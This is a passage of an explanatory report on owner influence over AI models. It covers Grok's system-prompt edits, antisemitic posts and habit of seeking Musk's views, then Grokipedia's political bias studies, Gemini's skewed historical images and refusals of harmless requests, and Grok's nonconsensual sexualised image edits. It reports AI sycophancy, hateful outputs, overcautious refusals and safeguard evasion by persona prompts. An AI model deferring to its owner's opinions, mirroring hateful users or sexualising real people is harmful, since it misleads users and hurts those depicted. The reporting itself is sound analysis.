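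The politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are also a poor guide to GPT's recommendations. Altman gave to Democrats for years, but Begeek reports that he has supported more Republicans recently and says he did not finance the 2026 election. GPT's choices still heavily favored Democrats. Grok's choices are much closer to the politics of Musk, who has spent more than $445 million supporting Republican candidates.

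Even Grok resembles its rivals in some ways. Hvylya's *Musk tried to build an anti-woke AI*, which draws on an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams, cites a study in which Grok's fact-checks on X roughly agreed with those of professional fact-checkers when it could search the web. Grok also labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats' posts. Some conservatives would call that a left-wing slant, but it could equally mean that more of the Republican posts in the sample were false. In that case, a version of Grok that flagged both parties equally often would be less accurate. Any test that scores factual claims as political has the same problem.

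Shared training can't explain everything, though. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post, under the same word limit that led GPT-5.5 to present only one. Google and OpenAI probably train on broadly similar text, so the difference more likely comes from what each company did afterwards. A company evidently has considerable control over how much of a model's lean reaches users. Leaving the lean in place is also a choice, even if the company did not choose its direction. The companies' training text is also similar partly because they all decided to collect it.

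Shared training also can't easily explain why Grok differed from five other models, each from a different company, on proposals about migration, crime and gender in Sweden. The researchers chose the proposals on which the models differed most, so some large gaps were inevitable, but chance would not make Grok differ in the same direction so often. xAI must have done something differently, in its choice of training text, its fine-tuning or both. The direction matches Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. Comparisons between companies can't establish that his wish was the reason, because xAI's staff might have made the same changes to attract conservative customers or to correct what they saw as a left-wing bias.

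## Grok and Grokipedia: what happens when an owner intervenes

Comparisons with other chatbots show that Grok is different, but not whether Elon Musk made it so. Grok's own history is better evidence, because Musk complains about its answers in public and users have been able to read many of the instructions xAI gives it. For most incidents since early 2025, outsiders know what Grok wrote and often which instruction came before it, but rarely who asked for that instruction.

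### Two edits that xAI blamed on its staff

In February 2025, X users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line was real. Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, that xAI removed it once people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

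Days earlier, Grok had embarrassed the company by answering that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. An employee could therefore have wanted to protect Musk without any order from him. Even if Babuschkin's account is true, it may show how an owner's interests can influence a product, since staff can guess what he would like. The edit had little lasting effect. When Nolan asked Grok the question, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

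In the early hours of May 14, Grok began to answer unrelated questions on X with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who comes from South Africa, has promoted this debunked conspiracy theory, according to *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026). xAI again blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, it said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI also did not say at the time whether the same edit had led Grok to question the Holocaust's death toll, according to The Decoder (2025).

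Musk is a natural suspect because of the May edit's subject, but an employee who shared his views or hoped to please him could also have written it. In response to the incident, xAI promised to review every prompt change and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. From then on, outsiders could compare successive versions of the prompts.

### "Politically incorrect" answers and the antisemitic posts

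In June 2025 an X user complained that Grok was too progressive because it said that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that answer, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Around that weekend the company published new instructions for Grok to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated.

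The evidence of Musk's influence is stronger here than in February or May. Nobody at xAI called these edits unauthorised, and they addressed the fault Musk had complained about. No public document shows him asking for those words, but xAI very probably wrote them to satisfy him.

On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off its replies that evening, and the next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later apologised and explained, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back old instructions it no longer meant to use. They stayed active for 16 hours. Engineers tested the instructions and blamed three for the posts: not to be afraid of offending "people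 who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's view, these led Grok to echo hateful posts instead of declining to join in.

Other evidence makes this plausible. Migliarini and colleagues collected Grok's conversations on X and found that users could get past its safeguards simply by giving it a persona or getting it to mirror their tone. But some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, and mirroring explains those less well.

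It is harder to tell whether the new "politically incorrect" line contributed. The Decoder dates it to July 6 and PolitiFact to the holiday weekend. If they are right, the line predated the July 7 update, which fits xAI's claim that the update set off the posts. But Lucas Hansen, the programmer whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, dated the change to Monday, July 7, so both changes may have come within a day of the posts. The two explanations also overlap, because one of the old lines xAI blamed expressed much the same attitude as the new one. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI's revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims, provided "empirical evidence" supported them.

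That July, Musk also promised to replace Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation. The answer changed from misinformation to low fertility rates, which WBUR (2025) notes matched his own position. The complaint, the promise and both answers are public, but the edit that connected them is not. A general instruction to distrust the media might have removed misinformation from first place, and chatbots can also answer the same question differently by chance. Neither explains very well why the new answer was one of Musk's favourite subjects. It is reasonable to infer that xAI changed Grok to suit him, though perhaps not with an instruction about birth rates.

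### How Grok 4 came to search for Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, that same month. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up what Musk thought before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how he reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked whom "you" support in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for Musk's posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Its visible reasoning included the remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It answered "Israel".

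Willison expected to find an instruction that caused this, so he asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the system prompt instructed Grok to look for sources representing every side of controversial questions.

His explanation was that Grok searched for Musk's views because it could identify Musk as its owner. The system prompt identified the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI", and it had learned elsewhere that Musk owns xAI. The user wanted a one-word answer about whom "you" support, but the model's reasoning stated that it had no personal opinions. Searching for its owner's view was one way to produce an answer, and Musk's views are easy to find because he posts so much on the platform that Grok can search.

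Other tests support this account. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on both sides. When another user tested the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". Both searches were ways to find an opinion that Grok could present as its own. The Decoder reports that Grok 4 also looked up Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

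Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought Grok might search for Musk's views because it assumed the user wanted to know xAI's or Musk's opinion, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Kellogg, a software architect quoted in the same article, thought the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok". xAI could have trained the model to prefer answers that agreed with Musk, and reading the system prompt would not reveal this. A model's account of its reasoning is also unreliable, though the searches certainly took place.

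On July 15 xAI gave almost the same explanation as Willison. It said the model, knowing xAI had built it, searched for what the company or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI had an interest in an innocent explanation, but Willison had reached it four days earlier from evidence that others could check. To stop the searches, xAI added a line to the prompt saying that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also found a new instruction not to search the web or X for information about Grok's identity. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, its searches had been turning up the "MechaHitler" meme.

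An owner's views can therefore affect a chatbot's answers even if nobody at the company has changed anything to please him. A published system prompt can show that the company told the model to favour its owner, but a prompt that never mentions him does not show that his views have no effect.

### The New York Times's test of the prompts

In September 2025 The New York Times published *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, which measured the effect of the prompt edits. Its reporters used Grok's API to apply system prompts that xAI had published between May and July, and repeatedly asked 41 political questions under each one. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By July 11, according to The Decoder, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

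One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

This is close to an experiment. If the reporters used the same model throughout, as The Decoder's description suggests, then only the prompt varied and training cannot explain the differences. The result supports Hansen's view that the prompt moved Grok to the right that July, over Brookings's view that fine-tuning was the more likely cause. But using one model has a drawback, because people who used Grok on X in May may have had an older model and seen somewhat different answers.

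Editing the prompt was a clumsy way to make Grok agree with Musk, if that was the aim. Grok's answers on social questions moved to the left over the same period, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, so the edits did not make it conservative on everything. In one exception, Grok answered on July 8 that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and three days later that there were two. The first fix after the antisemitic posts also pushed Grok's answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed it within days.

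xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. On the same questions it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused the slant of the public version. That is fair as a description of the instructions, which somebody at xAI chose to write. It goes too far if it means that xAI intended every answer they produced, since the company plainly did not want the ones about Hitler.

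### Praise for Musk, and the events of 2026

In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk so extravagantly that people on X made a game of prompting it. When the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked for the greatest person in history, Grok named Musk (MobileSyrup, 2025). Other answers called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and a better film star than Tom Cruise. Many of these posts then disappeared from X, and xAI appeared to be deleting them, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

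Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me". Some users were trying to provoke ridiculous comparisons, but The Daily Beast objected that many of the questions were open-ended, and Suzdaltsev's question did not mention Musk. The praise could have come from an instruction to defend Musk, from training that rewarded favourable answers about him, or from Grok 4's tendency, seen in July, to use its maker's views as a guide to its own. Musk did not identify a fault that outsiders could look for, and the public evidence does not favour any of these causes. The episode embarrassed him, so he probably did not want these particular answers, though he might have wanted milder ones.

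In 2026 Musk made Grok's politics part of its marketing. When xAI began to release Grok 4.20 early that year, he called it "BASED", online slang for being unapologetic about unfashionable opinions. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that he and others on X shared its answers on cultural issues alongside those of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. By then there was little doubt that xAI wanted Grok to differ politically from its rivals. It was harder to tell how much this reflected Musk's convictions and how much a search for customers, because either motive could have led to the same product.

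Musk has not insisted on using only xAI's own models, however. In October 2026 he said that a product called Grok Bot would also use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, along with tools for images and music. He gave the reason as "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). xAI can still write instructions for Claude, but it has no control over how Anthropic trained the model.

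On November 8, 2026, Musk replied to a meme about "white guilt" that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and asked Grok whether its claims were true. Grok rated them "mostly accurate". Landymore describes the meme as supremacist and its claims about slavery in Africa as racist myths. Another user then asked Grok to confirm that Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered "Yes", quoted posts in which the account had welcomed being called a Nazi, and added that Musk had replied to it and shared its posts several times before. Within a day or so, Grok had given one answer that supported Musk and another that embarrassed him. Both agreed with what the person asking seemed to expect, so a tendency to agree with users may explain them better than loyalty to Musk or independence from him.

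### What Grokipedia did to politicians' biographies

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokepedia". Its articles give researchers better material than a chatbot does because they are public and most have a counterpart on Wikipedia. Grokipedia may also have more influence than its readership suggests. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026). Users' proposed corrections have gone unreviewed since about April 2026, so Grok's text mostly stands as written.

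*What did Elon change?* by Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), an early comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer and used poorer sources. Grokipedia relied on unreliable sources more often, and differed more from Wikipedia, on political and controversial subjects than on others. This account comes from *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* by Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), who warn that results for Grokipedia's first version may not hold for the current one. In their own sample, the average article shrank from about 15,500 words to 6,500 between the two versions.

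Vlahos and colleagues collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world who served in government between 2016 and 2023. They took each politician's ideology from experts' ratings of their party on nine scales, such as economic policy and gay rights. Four language models rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), using a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased. The table shows how far the average article was from neutral, in either direction.

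| Model acting as judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The ratings varied far more between judges than between encyclopedias. Claude rated only a quarter of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. Nobody has checked the ratings against human readers. Grok's verdict against its own work is also less striking than it sounds, because its ratings of the two encyclopedias differed so little. Wikipedia's definition of neutrality might have favoured Wikipedia, so the researchers repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without it. About 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

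The difference between Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's ratings of politicians varied with their parties' ideology. For each politician, Vlahos and colleagues subtracted the Grokipedia rating from the Wikipedia rating and estimated how the difference changed with each scale, holding the other eight constant. A politician's Grokipedia rating rose by 0.226 points relative to Wikipedia for each standard deviation their party was further right on economics, and fell by 0.172 for each standard deviation it was more favourable to gay rights. The nine scales together explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings but only 6% in Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also gave better treatment to politicians from parties with a stronger commitment to free elections, so it did not favour everything associated with the populist right.

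Koch and Posztos studied American politicians in more detail and tested for Musk's influence directly. They compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,162 Democrats and Republicans in February 2026. On November 8, five days after the midterm elections, they repeated the comparison with 1,614, including current members of Congress and that year's candidates. A program that classifies political text estimated, for every sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. The researchers defined an article's lean as the average of the first minus the average of the second:

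lean = mean P(author supports conservatives) − mean P(author supports liberals)

Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report, for example, that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law in 2019 banning most abortions once a doctor can detect a heartbeat. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author near 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and near 1 for Grokipedia's.

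Grokipedia made conservative politicians' biographies sound more conservative than Wikipedia did, and those of the most liberal politicians more liberal. In February, 89% of the Republicans had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia, with an average shift of 0.126, while the average Democrat's biography hardly moved (0.001). Those averages suggest favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos found a different pattern when they considered how politicians had voted. For the 1,022 who had served in Congress, they used DW-NOMINATE, a standard score that places members from left to right according to their recorded votes. An article's lean rose by 0.210 for each unit of that score on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice as steeply. The ratio was almost the same for current members of Congress, and it held up within each party.

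"Stretching" is a good description of this pattern, but the stretch is not centred. The researchers' equation for the difference between the encyclopedias is

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × DW-NOMINATE score

A politician with a score of zero, the midpoint of the scale, would still move right by 0.067. Only those left of about −0.3 would move left. This explains why the average Democrat stays in place while almost every Republican moves. Grokipedia exaggerates the differences between politicians and also shifts most of them to the right.

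Koch and Posztos then looked at races in which America PAC, Musk's political fund, had spent at least $100,000 in 2024 or 2026. The average shift was 0.172 for the 27 Republicans in those races and 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without the fund's money. The difference was only 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.072. Grokipedia also had not edited the first group's articles more often during the campaign.

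These numbers make it unlikely that anyone gave Musk's candidates substantially better biographies than other Republicans. A smaller favour is still possible, because the top of the interval is half the shift that other Republicans received, and 58 politicians are too few to narrow the interval much. More importantly, the test compares Republicans only with each other. If Musk's politics had led xAI to treat all conservatives more kindly, both groups would have benefited equally and the difference would still have been close to zero. The fund's spending is also an imperfect guide to which politicians Musk likes, since a donor may put money where a race is close. The test did not cover articles on immigration, gender or Musk's own companies.

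Koch and Posztos suggest an explanation that does not involve Musk. The model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Any language model might do this, but the researchers did not ask others to write the same biographies. Their classifier also cannot distinguish a text that takes a conservative's side from one that describes conservative positions at length. This limitation could explain why the two studies appear to conflict. In Koch and Posztos's results, the most liberal Americans sound more liberal on Grokipedia, while Vlahos and colleagues found that it treats socially liberal politicians less favourably. An article could do both by describing a politician's liberal positions at length and disapproving of them.

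Both studies measure distance from Wikipedia, which may itself lean left. Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier work that found Wikipedia described public figures on the right somewhat more negatively than those on the left. Some of Grokipedia's shift might therefore be a correction, as Musk's defenders could argue. But a correction would not make the most liberal politicians sound even more liberal, and it should have led the judges to find less bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

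### How far an owner can steer a model

Grok has kept contradicting Musk through every round of changes. In 2025 it told one X user that the platform's compliance with Turkish orders to block opposition accounts "aligns with Erdogan's censorship goals", in a conversation that Migliarini and colleagues reproduce. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test by the software company Promptfoo, rated Grok more right-leaning than most rivals but still left of centre, and found it harsher on Musk's companies than any other model tested. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told The New York Times that Musk wants to control Grok and that "every day you see Grok completions that are critical of Elon".

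This is good evidence that Musk does not fully control Grok, but Grok's criticism of him is a poor measure of its political slant. In October 2026, when Convovo asked Grok to name candidates, 92% of its choices between the main parties were Republicans. Less than three weeks later, Grok confirmed that Musk was talking to a Nazi account. Anyone could read those posts, and a chatbot that denied they existed would have been useless for checking claims. An owner probably has more freedom to shape answers to questions that no search can settle, such as which party deserves a vote.

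Quick changes also had effects xAI did not want. An instruction to be less afraid of causing offence, or to trust the media less, applies to everything the model writes, so the company can correct the answer its owner complained about without knowing what else it has altered. That would explain why xAI reversed itself so often in July 2025.

Changing a model through training is slower than changing its instructions, but probably more thorough. Musk has said that he wants to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts". In the summer of 2025, the version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions answered much like ChatGPT and Gemini. A year later, Bruinsma and colleagues found Grok well to the right of five other models on several Swedish issues, even though they probably tested it without the app's system prompt. The two tests used different questions in different languages, so they are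 not a proper before-and-after comparison, but they suggest that xAI had moved part of the slant from its instructions into the model.

Outsiders would find such a slant much harder to trace. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* gives an example from 2025, when the climate scientist Andrew Dessler noticed that Grok 3 was promoting fringe views that earlier versions had not. When asked why, Grok's response cited xAI's efforts, under Musk's direction, to make it "politically neutral". That explanation could have come from news stories about Grok, and nobody outside the company could check it.

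Published prompts are an incomplete record of the instructions a model receives. By xAI's account, old code added instructions in July 2025 that the company did not mean to use, and Convovo's requests to Grok carried hidden text that its researchers could not read. The public knows about Musk's interventions largely because he announces them on X. An owner who privately asked his engineers to rank training answers differently could change a model just as much, and outsiders might find only a slant with many possible causes.

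## Image generators: Gemini's historical pictures and Grok's edited photographs

A company's choices about pictures are often visible at a glance, whereas researchers may need thousands of requests to detect a slant in a chatbot's text. Google and xAI made nearly opposite choices. In February 2024 Google's Gemini overrode some users' requests to show a wider range of people. From December 2025 xAI's Grok gave users so much freedom that many turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images.

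### What Gemini drew

Google added pictures of people to the Gemini app in early February 2024. Users who asked for historical figures got Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope. DiResta writes in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that this happened even when users asked for white Founding Fathers or male popes. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini also seemed to refuse requests for images of white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

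Google was trying to correct image models' tendency to reproduce whatever is most typical in the captioned pictures they learn from. If six in ten of the lawyers in those pictures were white men, a model that always drew the most typical lawyer would draw a white man every time, so its lawyers would be less varied than those in the pictures.

A company can correct for this by changing the user's request without showing the user. When the user types "a lawyer", a language model or a simple program adds a word such as "Asian" or "female", varying the word from one request to the next. The image model then draws whatever description it receives. In 2022 OpenAI announced a correction to its image generator DALL-E 2 that applied only when a request for a person did not specify race or gender. Without that limit, and without an exception for historical subjects, adding words could turn a request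 for a pope into a request for an Asian woman dressed as one.

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see players of only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan said that anyone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

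Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed users' requests or the image model itself. DiResta infers from the overridden requests that something happened between the prompt and the picture. Raghavan's post partly supports this inference, because he stresses in it that the app is separate from Google's underlying models.

### Google's politics or a bad fix

Some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith attempt that went wrong, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. Elon Musk, whose company sold a rival chatbot, took the first view and called Gemini's programming "racist" and "anti-civilizational". He also wrote that a senior Google executive had phoned him and promised to fix Gemini's racial and gender bias.

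Each side is partly right. Google chose to vary the people in its pictures, which is a value judgement, and Raghavan defended it openly. But it is hard to believe anyone at Google wanted pictures of Asian Nazis, which advanced no progressive cause and made the company look foolish. The historical pictures are better evidence of poor testing than of ideology. Politics may still have affected the testing, because a team worried mainly about too little diversity may not think to check for too much.

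The refusals are harder to explain as a side effect of adding variety. If Gemini declined to draw a white family but drew a Black one, a rule about showing a range of people would not explain the difference. General overcaution might, if the model had learned to associate requests for white people with racist material. Raghavan mentions the caution but does not say whether it affected some groups more than others.

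Researchers could have helped distinguish the two readings by asking Gemini many times each for a Viking chief and a Zulu king, or for a white family and a Black family. If Gemini had varied the race of the Zulu kings as often as that of the Viking chiefs, and refused both families equally often, the likely cause would have been a crude rule applied to everyone. If it had altered or refused only the white subjects, the critics would have had a much stronger case. The pictures that spread online can't replace such a test, because people shared the failures and had little reason to share the successes.

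Outsiders can no longer test the version that failed, but Google's records could still help show whether the company made a mistake or was pursuing an agenda. The wording of any added instruction would show whether it treated races differently, and the list of requests staff tried before launch would show whether they had considered history at all. Evidence that managers had seen the female popes and released the feature anyway would be strong evidence against the company. The quick pause is weak evidence either way, since Google would have had reason to stop in both cases.

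### Grok's edited photographs

Raghavan wrote that Google had also tuned Gemini to avoid sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. xAI was far more permissive about both. It had advertised Grok from the beginning as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject, and its image and video tool, Grok Imagine, had a "Spicy" mode for sexualised clips. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the state of Virginia says xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users in December 2025. On X, users could ask Grok to alter a photograph somebody else had posted. Many asked it to sexualise pictures of women, and some asked it to do the same to pictures of children.

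The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had generated. It estimated that users had created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between December 29 and January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children (Silverman 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than "illegal", but no plausible error would make the problem small.

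Musk joined in at first. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, describes how Musk had Grok put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". He mocked only himself, but he also advertised the feature to a huge audience. After reports that people were editing pictures of children this way, he warned that anyone who misused Grok would "suffer consequences".

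xAI first limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying users, which Virginia alleges in its lawsuit "simply made that generation profitable". On January 14, X announced that the public Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, anywhere in the world. X promised to block other ways of generating such images only in places where the images are illegal, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok privately with photographs of themselves and colleagues. It still produced sexualised images, even after they told it that the people shown had not consented, Gairola (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*.

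### Regulators and courts

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. On January 12 the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), began investigating whether X had protected people in Britain from illegal content. By October Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). French authorities searched X's Paris offices in February.

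The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had published three annual assessments without mentioning Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it in the assessments. If X could leave it out, any platform could avoid scrutiny of a chatbot by treating it as a separate product, even when the chatbot answers in the platform's own threads.

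In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14 and later ordered xAI to stop. Attorneys general from 35 states and other jurisdictions, including New York and Wyoming, also wrote to the company. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection laws, arguing that they had misled the public about Grok's safeguards. New Mexico sued on December 1 and also named Musk personally. Its complaint alleges that Grok generated dozens of sexualised images of people in the state, including children, and that the companies ignored years of warnings (Singh, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*).

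xAI has gone to court too. In July it challenged a Minnesota law that bans technology for making fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) reports that xAI accepts the state's interest in stopping people from distributing such images without consent. It objects that the law also covers images whose subjects agreed to them or made them. That objection is reasonable, since an adult who alters a picture of herself harms nobody.

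The same month, xAI sued a user accused of making abusive images of children with Grok, and asked the court to make him pay for the lawsuits his victims had brought against the company. xAI can defend users' freedom to make lawful images and hold them responsible for illegal ones without contradicting itself. But if xAI won both cases, it would remain free to offer the tool while users paid for much of the harm.

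### Free speech or failed safeguards

xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames the users. In a November statement, it said that they had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It also said that it had acted promptly, and that software now screens every request and every finished image. In its suit against the user, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports of suspected abuse to the US clearing house for such material, leading to at least 244 arrests.

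These figures show that xAI acts against some offenders after the fact, but they do little to explain why the tool complied in the first place. Oregon's complaint also alleges that fewer than a tenth of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had sent since 2025 were initially usable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. The claim that users evaded the safeguards fits some cases, since people did trade ways around Grok's limits, but in the first weeks simple requests in public threads were enough.

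Other evidence suggests that xAI chose weak safeguards. According to Virginia's lawsuit, xAI told Grok in its published instructions to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (The Washington Post) that in spring 2025 xAI asked some staff to sign a pledge to work with sexual material. Dodds, summarising their investigation, writes that Musk pushed for sexual content to make Grok more popular, and that xAI cut safeguards and ignored employees' warnings. Virginia and Oregon rely heavily on such news reports, so their lawsuits add less independent evidence than they might appear to.

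Musk says the dispute is about free speech, and said in January that the UK wanted to suppress free speech. While buying Twitter in 2022, he wrote that by free speech he meant speech that the law allows. X's promise to block images only where they are illegal follows that principle closely. X also lets adults post consensual pornography, so a permissive image tool suited the platform.

Grok's images violated its owner's own standards. X's rule for pornography requires the consent of the people shown, but Grok produced new images of people without their consent. Musk's free-speech principle can't justify sexualised images of children either, because they are illegal in most countries. Most likely, xAI deliberately allowed sexual content, partly to attract users, and did too little to keep real people and children out of it. Musk's view of free speech helps explain the permissiveness, but the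 commercial motive is better documented.

### Why neutrality is harder in pictures

A picture can't present opposing arguments or caveats the way a chatbot's answer can. When a user asks whether to raise the minimum wage, a chatbot can give the case for and against. It can also explain that nobody knows what Jesus looked like, but an image generator has to give him a skin colour.

Generating several pictures can help with a request such as "a lawyer", because each can show a different person. Somebody still has to decide whether the proportions should match lawyers in the user's country, lawyers worldwide or the general population, and any choice would annoy some people. Many users also need only one picture, for a slide or a poster, so they would see a single lawyer even if the generator got the proportions right across all its users.

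Extra pictures are less useful when the subject is a political argument. If a user asks for an image of illegal immigration, the generator might draw an exhausted family and then a smuggler with a gun. Both pictures are one-sided, and neither shows how common such scenes are or gives a reason for any policy, which a paragraph of text could do.

Some other definitions of neutrality still work. Companies can treat mirrored requests equally, for example by drawing an unflattering cartoon of a Republican as readily as one of a Democrat. They can put accuracy first when the historical record is clear, which would have prevented Gemini's female popes. They can also refuse a whole category of requests, as Google did when it paused pictures of people, but this also blocks uncontroversial requests, such as one for a picture of a veterinarian.

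DiResta proposes that companies disclose the instructions and edits that shape what their products generate. An image generator could show users the full request it received, including any words the company added. Users who asked for a pope and saw "Asian woman" added to their request would have known why they got the picture they did, and could have deleted the words if the company let them.

Most of the people in Grok's edited photographs had not requested the edits and had no say in them. Disclosure to users would not have helped them. Neither would political neutrality, since Grok could have altered pictures of Democrats and Republicans equally often and done just as much harm. The coalition of attorneys general asked xAI to let all X users decide whether Grok may edit what they post, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office.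 That would protect people who post their own photographs, but not someone whose picture a classmate or a former partner uploads.

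## Do slanted answers change users' minds, and does competition correct them?

Defenders of owners' freedom argue that users of a slanted chatbot, unlike the people in Grok's edited photographs, can notice the slant, allow for it and leave. That defence is much weaker if slanted answers change users' minds without their noticing, or if leaving is hard.

### Chatbots told to take a side

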